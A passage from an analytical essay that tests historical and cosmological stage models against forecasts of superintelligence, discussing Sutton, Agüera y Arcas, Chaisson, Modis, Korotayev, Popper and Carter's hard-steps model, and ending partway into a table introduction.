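When Sutton does give dates, he does not derive them from the sequence. The slides give, as an educated guess, a 25 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030, a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040 and a 10 per cent chance that it never does. The next slide shows computing power per thousand dollars doubling every eighteen months. He repeated the odds for 2030 and 2040 in March 2025, in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, which again linked them to cheaper computing.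 Three months later, in a lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. He also called AI the inevitable next step of the universe in that lecture, so he evidently thinks a step can be both inevitable and distant.

Sutton expects a wait for a technical reason. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end for superintelligence, which he thinks needs agents that keep learning while people use them. Neural networks that learn continually tend to forget old knowledge or lose the ability to acquire new knowledge, and Sutton said of a reliable solution that "we don't have it yet". Other researchers expect language models to serve as the foundation for such learning, which could make the wait much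 shorter, and we can't tell who is right from the stages of the universe.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that AI methods which scale with computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. But he told Patel that this was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and that it need not hold for the next seventy years because it held for the last seventy. The same caution applies to a pattern of four cosmic stages, each of which came about in a different way.

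### Selection and cooperation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, offers one mechanism for the whole sequence from the first cells onwards. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he treats AI as a major evolutionary transition, a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, entities that could once replicate on their own join into a larger whole and can then replicate only as part of it. They divide the work, and new ways of storing and transmitting information arise to support the whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight transitions in 1995, starting with molecules in compartments and ending with human language, and including complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular bodies and insect colonies.

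Agüera y Arcas extends the list to farming, cities and industry. He compares the way people joined with heat engines in the Industrial Revolution to the way early cells joined with the ancestors of mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. He compares electrification, which followed, to the addition of a nervous system. He places AI next because, until the 2020s, only human brains did the more complex modelling of the world. He expects artificial predictors of similar complexity to outnumber people soon.

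Selection acting on partnerships drives the transitions, without needing a goal. A partnership that predicts its surroundings better is more likely to survive. Agüera y Arcas argues that the transitions speed up because better predictors are also better learners, which makes them readier to form the next partnership. His account doesn't provide a timetable, because he gives no rate at which the gaps shrink and leaves open whether there have been eight transitions, a dozen or a few more.

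AI only partly fits the definition. To show how far people now depend on machines, Agüera y Arcas imagines a weapon whose electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the United States. The country would have coped in 1924, when half of households had electricity, but he argues that mass death would quickly follow today. This is good evidence of dependence, but the definition requires the parts to replicate as a unit. People and power grids don't replicate that way, and computers never replicated on their own before people came to rely on them. The division of labour and the new ways of carrying information are a much better match.

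He also questions the usual division of AI into narrow systems that do single tasks, general systems that match people and superhuman systems that exceed them. He thinks AI became general when developers trained large language models to predict text and people began to use them interactively, because such a model can attempt any task that someone can describe. He compares this with ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. Later computers were vastly faster but not different in kind. He also sees a case for dating general AI to the 1940s, because systems trained for one task seem to learn much the same representations as general ones. He finds it almost absurd to argue over which point in a continuous progression should count as the start.

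He also does not expect a threshold at superintelligence, because he considers humanity collectively superintelligent already, even though individuals know surprisingly little. In one study he cites, most people could not correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they owned one.

If he is right, superintelligence will not arrive as a distinct event. A forecaster can still date it, because continuous progress crosses a given threshold at a particular time, just as water that warms smoothly reaches 60 degrees at a particular moment. The Google DeepMind definition, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, sets such a threshold. Humanity's collective ability is the standard a machine would have to beat, so it is not evidence that a machine has done so.

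In a later paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the earlier transitions to predict what form the next one will take. They argue that if AI follows the same path, its growth will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people. They think the idea of a single godlike mind is almost certainly wrong. In their account, each jump in intelligence came from a new kind of group. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could help run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy.

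Evans and colleagues cite two current reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which generate debates between different perspectives while they work on a problem. Nobody trained the models to do this, and researchers who amplified the debates found that they helped to cause the models' better results on hard problems. Base models, which have not yet had training in reasoning, also became more conversational when researchers rewarded them only for accuracy. These findings support the view that disagreement helps reasoning, but the debates take place inside one model, so they are just as compatible with a single powerful system. A large society of AI agents could also meet the definition of superintelligence if it worked as one system. The argument therefore concerns how a superintelligence would be organised and leaves open whether one will exist.

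The biological record also complicates Sutton's picture of succession, because a transition can leave the older forms in place. As Antikythera notes, complex cells did not replace bacteria, and social insects did not replace solitary ones. However, the forms that survive may have little power. Chimpanzees have survived alongside people, for example, but people decide how much forest the chimpanzees keep.

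### Energy flow

Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, looks for a driver that also applies to stars and galaxies. He measures complexity by energy rate density, the amount of energy that passes through a system per unit of time and mass. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 ergs per second per gram, or 0.0002 watts per kilogram. The Sun has vastly more energy than a leaf, but far less of it flows through each kilogram. Chaisson's companion paper, *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), adds values for societies and machines.

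| System | Energy rate density (watts per kilogram, approximate) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Industrial society 200 years ago | 30 |
| World society in the early 2010s | 50 |
| ENIAC, 1940s | 6.4 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 32 |
| Laptop, early 2010s | 28 |
| Commercial airliner | 1,000 |
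| Military jet | 10,000 |

The mechanism is a kind of selection. Every ordered system needs a flow of energy to keep its structure, and without one a star collapses and a plant withers. Each kind of system fails if the flow is too small and breaks down if it is too large, so the systems that stay within their range tend to last. Chaisson says that time's arrow points at nothing in particular, "and certainly not humanity", and he calls the process purposeless, uncaring and unpredictable.

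On this view, a technological singularity is real but unexceptional. Chaisson expects smart machines to challenge humanity's place as the most complex thing known. He ranks this with the origins of stars, life, multicellular organisms and language, each of which surpassed everything before it, and he doubts that it will be the culmination of anything. He also expects people and machines to coexist, as earlier systems did, possibly to their mutual benefit.

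Chaisson is sceptical of forecasting, but he calls it "inevitable, indeed quite ordinary" that new forms of complexity will emerge. His own physics supports only the weaker claim that a flow of energy makes more complex systems possible. Thermodynamics, he writes, specifies "what can happen not what necessarily will happen".

Chaisson says explicitly that energy rate density need not measure intelligence, and the figures for machines show how much the two can differ. A military jet scores more than 350 times as high as a laptop. The laptop scores about four times as high as ENIAC and slightly lower than the Cray-1. Chaisson suggests that rising energy rate density may underlie Moore's law, but by his own figures the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. Transistor counts therefore quadrupled in three years, while energy rate density took half a century to quadruple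 between ENIAC and the laptop. The cosmic trend could continue through faster aircraft, without any gain in intelligence.

The trend doesn't yield a date either. Chaisson calls the growth exponential because the values for societies and for machines form straight lines on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Korotayev found the same mistake in Kurzweil. In Chaisson's data for human ancestors and societies, energy use per kilogram roughly doubles each time the number of years before the present is divided by ten. It rises from 2 watts per kilogram three million years ago to 4 watts 300,000 years ago and 10 watts 10,000 years ago. A formula for this pattern becomes infinite at zero years before the present, which is whatever year the person drawing the chart counts from, so someone who drew it in 1900 would have found the infinity in 1900.

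The trend among living things is also disputed. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, reanalysed Chaisson's estimates and found no support for the claim that more advanced forms of life use more energy per kilogram. They argue that most life stays within universal limits, around one watt per kilogram. They also read civilisation's high consumption as a warning of possible collapse rather than a sign of order. If they are right, the large gap between stars and living things remains, but Chaisson's curve does not rise over the four billion years of biological evolution.

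### From a direction to a probability

History strongly supports the claim that machine intelligence is possible. Minds arose from matter once, without a designer, so the laws of physics allow them. History gives weaker support to the claim that machines can far exceed human intelligence, since nothing in the record has done so yet. That claim also needs the argument that engineers don't share the limits evolution worked under, such as slow neurons and a skull that has to fit through a birth canal.

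How likely superintelligence is to arrive eventually depends on how strong the driver is compared with whatever might stop it. Suppose that each year superintelligence has the same chance p of arriving, and a permanent obstacle, such as extinction or a lasting ban, has a chance q of occurring first. The probability that superintelligence ever arrives is then about p/(p + q). Sutton's 90 per cent requires p to be nine times q, whether both numbers are large or small.

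If p is 9 per cent a year and q is 1 per cent, superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within about seven years, provided it arrives at all. If p is 0.09 per cent and q is 0.01 per cent, the period is about 690 years. Both pairs of rates are consistent with 90 per cent confidence that superintelligence will come eventually. The ages of the universe don't help to choose between them, so Sutton used the price of computing when he wanted a date.

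## The view that the acceleration is ending

Theodore Modis is the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil charted and Korotayev fitted a curve to. He accepts that milestones have come faster and faster but, unlike Kurzweil, he thinks the pace is at its peak and the gaps between milestones will now lengthen. Korotayev also expects a slowdown, but for a different reason.

### Modis's bell curve

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) covers only human history, from the domestication of fire to AI. Modis collected 128 events, mostly from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list Modis had made with a colleague, and a ChatGPT list that he checked and edited. He sorted the events into time bins that widen towards the past, which produced 14 clusters. He then dated each cluster by the weighted average of its events' dates. One broad cluster,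 dated 1896, contains 19 events, including the spread of electricity and the First World War.

His next step turns the dates into amounts of complexity, which he describes intuitively as how difficult a system is to describe. He can't measure that directly for a whole society. Instead he defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumes that all 14 are equally important. The complexity that a milestone adds is then

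ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the importance and ΔT is the number of years to the next milestone. If I is 1, the internet, dated 1995 and followed by AI 28 years later, adds 1/28, or 0.036. Korotayev calls the same number the rate of milestones, so the two men differ only in the curve they draw through it.

Modis fits a bell curve, the slope of a logistic curve, against each milestone's number (1, 2, 3 and so on) instead of its calendar year. He argues that no logistic curve in calendar time could describe events that crowd together so much. Far below the peak, each milestone adds about 2.2 times as much as the one before, so each gap is about 2.2 times shorter, much as in the countdowns. The gaps stop shrinking near the peak and grow after it. The fitted peak is at milestone 13.75, just before AI.

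| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA structure, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | 29 (forecast) | 0.035 (forecast) |
| 15th milestone | 2052 (forecast) | 40 (forecast) | 0.025 (forecast) |
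| 16th milestone | 2092 (forecast) | 71 (forecast) | 0.014 (forecast) |

When Modis used only the 56 events that appear at least twice in his data, the next two dates were 2050 and 2085. The constants he reports for the main fit actually give 2049 and 2082, so the second date is uncertain by about a decade even if the bell-shaped curve is right. He describes a future of declining complexity, but in his formula every milestone still adds some complexity, so the total would keep rising, only more slowly.

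The weak point is that the decline is entirely extrapolated, since all thirteen values he fitted lie on the rising side of the curve. The evidence for a decline is that the gaps have lately been shrinking less. From the Renaissance onwards, each gap in the table is shorter than the last, by factors of 2.4, 2.3, 1.25 and 1.6 in turn. But the factor had already fallen to about 1.5 after the earliest burials and to 1.4 after classical antiquity, and it recovered both times.

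Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect a bell curve. When someone pours cream into coffee, the two layers are easy to describe at first, the swirls are hard to describe, and the final mixture is easy again. He thinks complexity in general rises and then falls in this way as disorder increases. But the Earth, unlike the cup, keeps receiving energy from the sun. The analogy also doesn't show when the peak will come. Modis applies it to the solar system too, which he places roughly halfway through a life of nearly ten billion years, and a peak that broad could easily allow millions more years of growing complexity.

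His best argument compares the bell curve with an exponential. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) fitted both curves to his older list of 28 milestones, which starts with the Big Bang. The exponential put the next milestones at 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change before the end of 2023, while the bell curve put them at 2033 and 2078. By 2012 he saw no candidate for the 2009 milestone, and AI eventually came between 2009 and 2033. That is good evidence against the exponential, but it doesn't establish that the future will mirror the past, as the bell curve assumes. Modis also used this symmetry to infer that the universe will end in about 15 billion years.

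### Why AI's own value is unknown

If superintelligence is a separate milestone about as important as the internet, the bell curve implies that it will not arrive before about 2050. Modis suggests that the milestone around 2050 could instead be a group of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. In that case, superintelligence might not arrive until the milestone of 2085 to 2092, or a later one.

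However, the 0.035 in the table for AI is a forecast. AI's actual value is one divided by the years until the 15th milestone, so nobody can calculate it until that milestone arrives. If superintelligence came in 2035 and counted as the 15th, AI's value would be 1/12, or 0.083. That is more than twice the height of the fitted peak, so the claim that the peak has passed would be wrong. The data up to 2023 can't rule this out.

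Even that outcome might not refute the model. A later analyst could group a superintelligence that arrived in 2035 with the AI of 2023, just as Modis grouped the First World War with electricity. The cluster's average date would then move by a few years, and the bell curve could still fit. The method also cannot represent a milestone far more important than the others, and many people expect superintelligence to be one.

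### Korotayev's turning point

Korotayev accepts the hyperbola but interprets its singularity date as a sign that the acceleration must end by about then. He draws on the example of world population. A slightly rounded version of von Foerster's formula gives the population in millions as 215,000 divided by the years left before 2027. The formula gives 3.8 billion for 1970, close to the true figure of 3.7 billion, but 17.9 billion for 2015, when the world had about 7.4 billion people. Population growth had stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, half a century before the singularity date, as birth rates fell. World economic output stopped following its own accelerating path at around the same time.

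Korotayev thinks the pace of milestones also began to slow some decades before 2027 to 2029. Others who work with such series agree. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko found a singularity date of 1981 and treats the years since as a deceleration. The physicist David LePoire's reasons for a slowdown are costlier energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physical science, and the need to spend more on protecting the environment.

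This case is stronger than Modis's because it identifies a measurable cause. If a growing supply of inventors drove the acceleration, slower population growth should weaken it. But this assumes that inventors are people. If AI systems can do research, the number of researchers can grow quickly even as birth rates fall, and the feedback between inventors and technological progress could resume.

A turning point is also when change is fastest. According to LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, only half the discoveries on a logistic learning curve have been made by that point. LePoire expects the next phase to include the integration of people with computers. Someone who accepts that the acceleration is ending could therefore still expect superintelligence within decades.

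### Innovations per head and per researcher

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, looked for a slowdown in a much longer list. He took 7,198 events since the 1450s from a published history of science and technology, counted them by year and divided the counts by world population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century. He interpreted this as a sign that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which new technology is possible but not worth its cost. He estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. American patents per head followed a similar pattern, peaking in 1916.

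Reason (2005), a libertarian magazine, called the list subjective and pointed out that patents per head had fallen by half by 1985 but were back to 75 per cent of their peak rate by 1999. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent law changed considerably over the period. The same article also reports that in 2012 a researcher named Woodley compared Huebner's rates with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. The decline is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one list, though two historians may still judge recent events in the same way.

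Dividing the number of innovations by population matters more, because a new technology arrives when someone invents it, however many other people are alive. The total number of innovations is therefore a better guide to when to expect one. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. Multiplying his formula by world population gives roughly 20 events a year in 1873, 40 around 1980 and 36 in 2000, so by his own figures total innovation rose for about a century after the supposed peak. He also accepts that the limit may lie in the human brain, and he names artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate again.

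*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) uses a better measure, research productivity, which it defines as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

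One reply is that a modern researcher adds more transistors to a chip than a predecessor did, though a smaller percentage, because doubling a chip with a billion transistors adds far more of them than doubling one with a few thousand. The percentage is still the right measure for sustaining exponential growth, and each percentage point clearly takes more research effort than it used to. But the chip progress that Bloom and colleagues measured had not slowed, because companies had hired enough people. Whether progress slows from here depends on whether research effort can keep doubling. That is hard with people alone, but it could be much easier with AI researchers, since developers can copy them.

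### Where the ceiling is

Modis argues more generally that every natural growth process follows an S-curve, even if it looks exponential at first. In the 2012 chapter, he argued that a process that has begun to transform society must already have reached around a tenth of its ceiling, because processes below that level are still fragile. He concluded from examples such as American oil and world population that the remaining growth is at most about 14-fold, too little for a singularity.

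Computing has exceeded Modis's limit. Kurzweil puts the gain in computing per dollar at 11,200-fold, starting from 2005, when he thought the steep part of the curve was beginning. Modis was mainly counting transistors on a chip, but he applied his limit to any trend that might contribute to a singularity.

He also forecast a ceiling on the spread of the internet, which makes a cleaner test. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, reported that 68 per cent of Americans, 45 per cent of Europeans and 8 per cent of everyone else were online. He declared the boom over and expected no significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades. By his 2012 chapter, the share online in the rest of the world had risen from 8 to 18 per cent, and he expected it to level off at 33 per cent ten years later. He was sure that internet use in Africa, China and India would eventually grow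 further, but only after a lull.

The predicted lull didn't come. Neokosmidis et al. (2015) report that 29.9 per cent of people in developing countries used the internet in 2013. By 2022, 5.3 billion people, about two-thirds of the world's population, were using it, according to World Bank figures that Asgari (2026) cites. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union was online, about 60 per cent of people elsewhere were too, nearly twice Modis's ceiling.

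Yet Modis was right that growth would follow an S-curve. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) found that world adoption had followed a smooth logistic path since it passed 9 per cent, and projected saturation from about 2030. *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026), from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, concludes that much of the internet is probably at that stage now. Knowing the shape of the curve was little help to Modis without the right estimate of its ceiling.

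Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that each curve builds on the last. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he writes that a method grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then a new method takes over. By 2001, computing had gone through five such methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In an exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil attributes these shifts to the pressure to find a new method, which grows as the limits of the old one become apparent.

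In *There will be no singularity*, Modis (2011) replies that stacked curves have periods of slow growth between them. He also argues in the 2012 chapter that a larger S-curve encloses the small ones and eventually levels off too. In this model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one, so cycles that keep getting shorter are a sign of exhaustion. This is hard to reconcile with his analysis of milestones. Modis says that each small curve starts with a fundamental change such as a major innovation, which is close to what he means by a milestone, but his bell curve has the shortest gaps between milestones in the middle. Shrinking gaps would mean that growth is nearly over on the S-curve model but still speeding up on the bell-curve model.

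The record of computing prices partly supports each man's view. Kurzweil found that the doubling time had fallen from three years in the first half of the twentieth century to one year by 2001, but he later put it at sixteen months. New methods have kept the growth exponential, as he predicted, but the growth rate has stopped rising.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard such disputes over the path of technology as more philosophical than technical, because they see them as disagreements about history. That seems too strong, since prices and user counts have shown parts of both forecasts to be wrong. Their view is more plausible for the distant ceiling, which early data barely constrain. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it flattens this century at around ten billion people or fewer. When he fitted one to population since the time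 of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way, so even the lowest estimate is more than 400 billion. Kurzweil concedes that computing also has a ceiling, but he expects superintelligence to arrive long before growth reaches it, which is compatible with an S-curve.

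## The view that history has no law of stages

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about which curve history follows, but both assume that it follows one. The philosopher Karl Popper rejected that assumption in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history develops by laws that people can use to predict its course. He had Marx and John Stuart Mill in mind, but anyone who says that superintelligence must follow intelligence because intelligence followed life is making the kind of claim he opposed.

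### Trends and laws

Popper's older argument turns on the difference between a law and a trend. A law covers every case of a certain kind, so researchers can test it on new cases. A trend is something that happened in one place over one period. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, which reprints long passages from the book, includes his example of a broken thread. To explain the break, a physicist needs a law (threads of this structure break under more than a pound) and an initial condition (someone hung two pounds on this one). From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

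1. The evolution of life on Earth, or of human society, is a single process that has happened once.
2. Many laws operate within it, such as those of chemistry and heredity, but a description of the whole process describes only one case.
3. Nobody can test a proposed law of the whole process, because there is no second case to test it on.
4. What people find in the record is therefore a trend, and a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.
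5. So nobody can deduce the next stage from the stages so far.

Popper compared looking for a law of history to watching a single caterpillar. Even a careful observer could not predict from it that the caterpillar would become a butterfly. We can predict this only because people have watched other caterpillars, but nobody has watched another intelligent species build a superintelligence or fail to.

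World population illustrates the fourth step. Von Foerster's hyperbola left out birth rates, so it could not predict that growth would slow when they fell. Popper's own example was the trend Marx described towards accumulating means of production, which we should hardly expect to continue if the population were shrinking rapidly. Popper thought historicists went wrong by failing to imagine conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

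Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without adding any "if", which is an obvious objection to Popper's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his answer. Astronomers start from conditional predictions, which state how bodies will move if they have certain masses and positions, and add the observation that the conditions hold. This works so far ahead only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, whereas human society is none of these.

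Popper's argument succeeds against anyone who claims to deduce the next stage, but it doesn't show that no law exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hudelson objected in 1980 that Popper had failed to rule out laws of social development, and Popper granted that someone might guess a true law from a single case. He also accepted that some trends have explanations. If a forecaster knows what keeps a trend going and has reason to think it will last, extending the trend is reasonable. Kurzweil's claim that each technology helps to build the next is an explanation of this kind, but it also needs an account of what could stop the process.

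### Predicting future knowledge

Popper came to think that he had only shown historicism to be a poor method. In the book's 1957 preface, which the blog post Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he announced an actual refutation:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
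3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

The first premise is hard to dispute, though Popper needs it to remain true in the future, which makes it a trend of the sort he warned against. His argument depends mostly on the second premise, which he defended by saying that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed then. He later published a more formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

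Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery but much less so about whether and when someone will make one. In the early 1970s, no chip engineer could have described the manufacturing methods of the 2010s, but a forecaster who said that transistor counts would keep doubling about every two years would have been right. Similarly, a mathematician can estimate the chance of proving a new theorem next year without knowing what it will be. Popper was ruling out scientific derivations of the future, and a forecaster who gives superintelligence a 40 per cent chance of arriving by some date is not claiming to have derived that it will.

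The premise weakens a forecast more when the forecast depends on a particular missing idea, such as the method of continual learning that Sutton thinks is needed. If he is right, Popper's argument helps explain why the date is so hard to estimate. Unknown ideas matter less if larger versions of existing methods are enough, because the date then depends mainly on quantities such as computing power.

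As Naimisha Forest quotes him, Popper says his refutation still allows economists and others to predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. It rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. This exception covers less of AI than of most subjects, because so much of AI's progress is new knowledge. But if nobody can predict what researchers will discover in the next ten years, a sceptic can't rule out that they will discover how to build superintelligence.

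Some historians look for general principles without claiming to prophesy. The researcher Peter Turchin builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them against historical data. For events such as the collapse of states, he can compare many societies, so he doesn't have to generalize from a single case. No society has reached superintelligence, so there are no past cases against which to test a model of its arrival.

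### Replaying evolution

Popper counted biological evolution as a single process, and biologists disagree about how differently it might have gone. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that evolution would go very differently if it were run again from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit that preserves animals from about 500 million years ago. Many of those animals had body plans that no living animal shares, and Gould saw no sign that the survivors had been better designed. The fossils include *Pikaia*, a small swimmer that he took for an early relative of the vertebrates. If its lineage had died out, there might have been no fish, mammals or people. Gould called this dependence on earlier accidents contingency.

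Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, replied with evidence of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to the same problem. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) summarises his conclusion that if life arises elsewhere, organisms similar to those on Earth will be inevitable. Eyes are the standard example. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. It also cites the octopus, which uses tools, although its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm.

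Gould and Conway Morris were partly answering different questions. Gould could be right that a replay of evolution would not produce *Homo sapiens*, even if some other animal came to do what humans do. A stage model needs only such an animal, since its "intelligence" stage doesn't have to be a primate. The evidence for convergence is good for components of intelligence, such as tool use and problem solving, but poor for the whole, because only one species that we know of has built a technological civilisation. Even if Conway Morris were entirely right, his argument would not cover superintelligence, because convergence is evidence about things that evolution has produced repeatedly, and nothing has yet produced a superintelligence.

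### Hard steps and observers

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason to distrust a completed sequence of stages. He started from a coincidence. Humans appeared roughly five billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about ten billion years. Biology and the physics of stars seemed to him to have nothing to do with each other, so he wondered why the two periods should be so close. As Mills and colleagues explain, he considered how long intelligent life would take to evolve on average if it had unlimited time:

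- If it takes far less than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- If it takes about as long as it took here, the match with the Sun's lifetime is an unexplained coincidence, which Carter found much less plausible than the alternatives.
- If it takes far longer, most planets never produce observers. On the few that do, the observers must appear before their star fails, and probably not long before.

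Carter chose the third and explained it by supposing that evolution had to pass one or more "hard" steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007), he defines a hard step as an essential step that is unlikely to happen in the time available. He also says we should treat ourselves as a random sample of the universe's intelligent observers. Any such observer will find that every necessary step succeeded in its own past, however improbable that step was.

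As an invented example, suppose that planets stay habitable for five billion years and that intelligence requires one hard step. In one universe the step takes 100 billion years on average, so about one planet in 20 passes it in time. In another it takes ten trillion years on average, so about one planet in 2,000 does. In both universes, the planets that pass the step do so about 2.5 billion years after becoming habitable, on average. Observers on those planets therefore can't tell from the date of the step which universe they are in, even though the step is a hundred times less likely in the second.

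With several hard steps, the average date of step number m in a sequence of n is

t = m × H / (n + 1)

where H is the planet's habitable lifetime. Four hard steps in five billion years would come on average at one, two, three and four billion years. Watson notes that this holds whatever the probability of each step, provided that all of them are unlikely in the time available.

A series of unlikely events can therefore look like an orderly progression. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. This spacing fits Carter's model quite well and is very different from that on Kurzweil's chart, where the gaps shrink from billions of years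 to decades.

The argument removes a reason to be confident that the next stage will come, but it gives no reason to doubt it. We must already have passed every step that observers need to exist. Superintelligence isn't one of those steps, so nothing guarantees that we will reach it, though doing so could still be easy.

The stages since humans appeared are also better evidence than the earlier ones. Farming and writing each began independently in several parts of the world, so neither was a fluke. There is still some selection effect, because people who ask about superintelligence mostly live in societies that already have computers.

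### Whether the steps were hard

Carter could think of no reason why intelligence would have been delayed if it evolves easily, so he rejected the idea that it does. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists know of many possible reasons for the delay. They begin with the evidence that each step happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking the steps improbable.

Later extinctions may have erased the evidence of other cases. Complex cells are known to have twice turned free-living bacteria into structures that carry out photosynthesis. The first time was more than a billion years ago and led to the structures found in plants. The second was only 90 to 140 million years ago, in an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Biologists long believed that the step had happened only once, until they recognised the second case. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they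 had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that the step had happened twice.

The first success may also prevent a second. An organism that fills a niche can outcompete any newcomer before the newcomer's biochemistry works well. It can also destroy the conditions it started in. Life began in air without oxygen, for example, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

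To explain why humans came so late, Mills and colleagues argue that the environment had to change first. Oxygen is their best-documented case.

| Development | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When the air reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | About 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed, but probably not before 2.2 billion years ago |
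| Humans | 53 to 59% | Reliably from about 400 million years ago |
| Industry that burns fuel | At least 88% | At about the same time as for humans |

On this account, evolution may be roughly predictable, with each development following once conditions on the planet allow it. Mills and colleagues don't claim that they have disproved hard steps or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

Mills and colleagues' explanation is weakest for the last step, the origin of humans. Humans could have breathed the air 400 million years ago but appeared only about 300,000 years ago. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years, so he counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues answer that many animals have some of these traits, and that humans may have driven rivals with similar intelligence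 to extinction. Such extinctions could explain why only one such species is alive today, but not why none appeared for hundreds of millions of years.

The two sides have moved closer on the earlier steps. Watson accepts that the planet needed time to change and adds a required wait of about 1.5 billion years to the model. The model then fits best with two or three hard steps, including the origin of humans, instead of four.

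Telescopes may help settle whether there are hard steps. If there are none, many sufficiently old Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich air, whereas Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly find none with a biosphere like the modern Earth's. Oxygen alone would not be decisive, because some lifeless reactions produce it, but oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of life. Planets with both gases would provide the additional cases that Popper's argument calls for.

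If Mills and colleagues are right, the sequence up to animals, and perhaps up to intelligence, is fairly dependable, which would help a stage model. But they explain each step by the particular conditions it needs, and we can't infer what a superintelligence needs from how much oxygen an animal needs.

### Beliefs about history in AI forecasts

Fisher and Severini trace disputes over AI's future to beliefs about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics, with a strong and a weak camp on each side.

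| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
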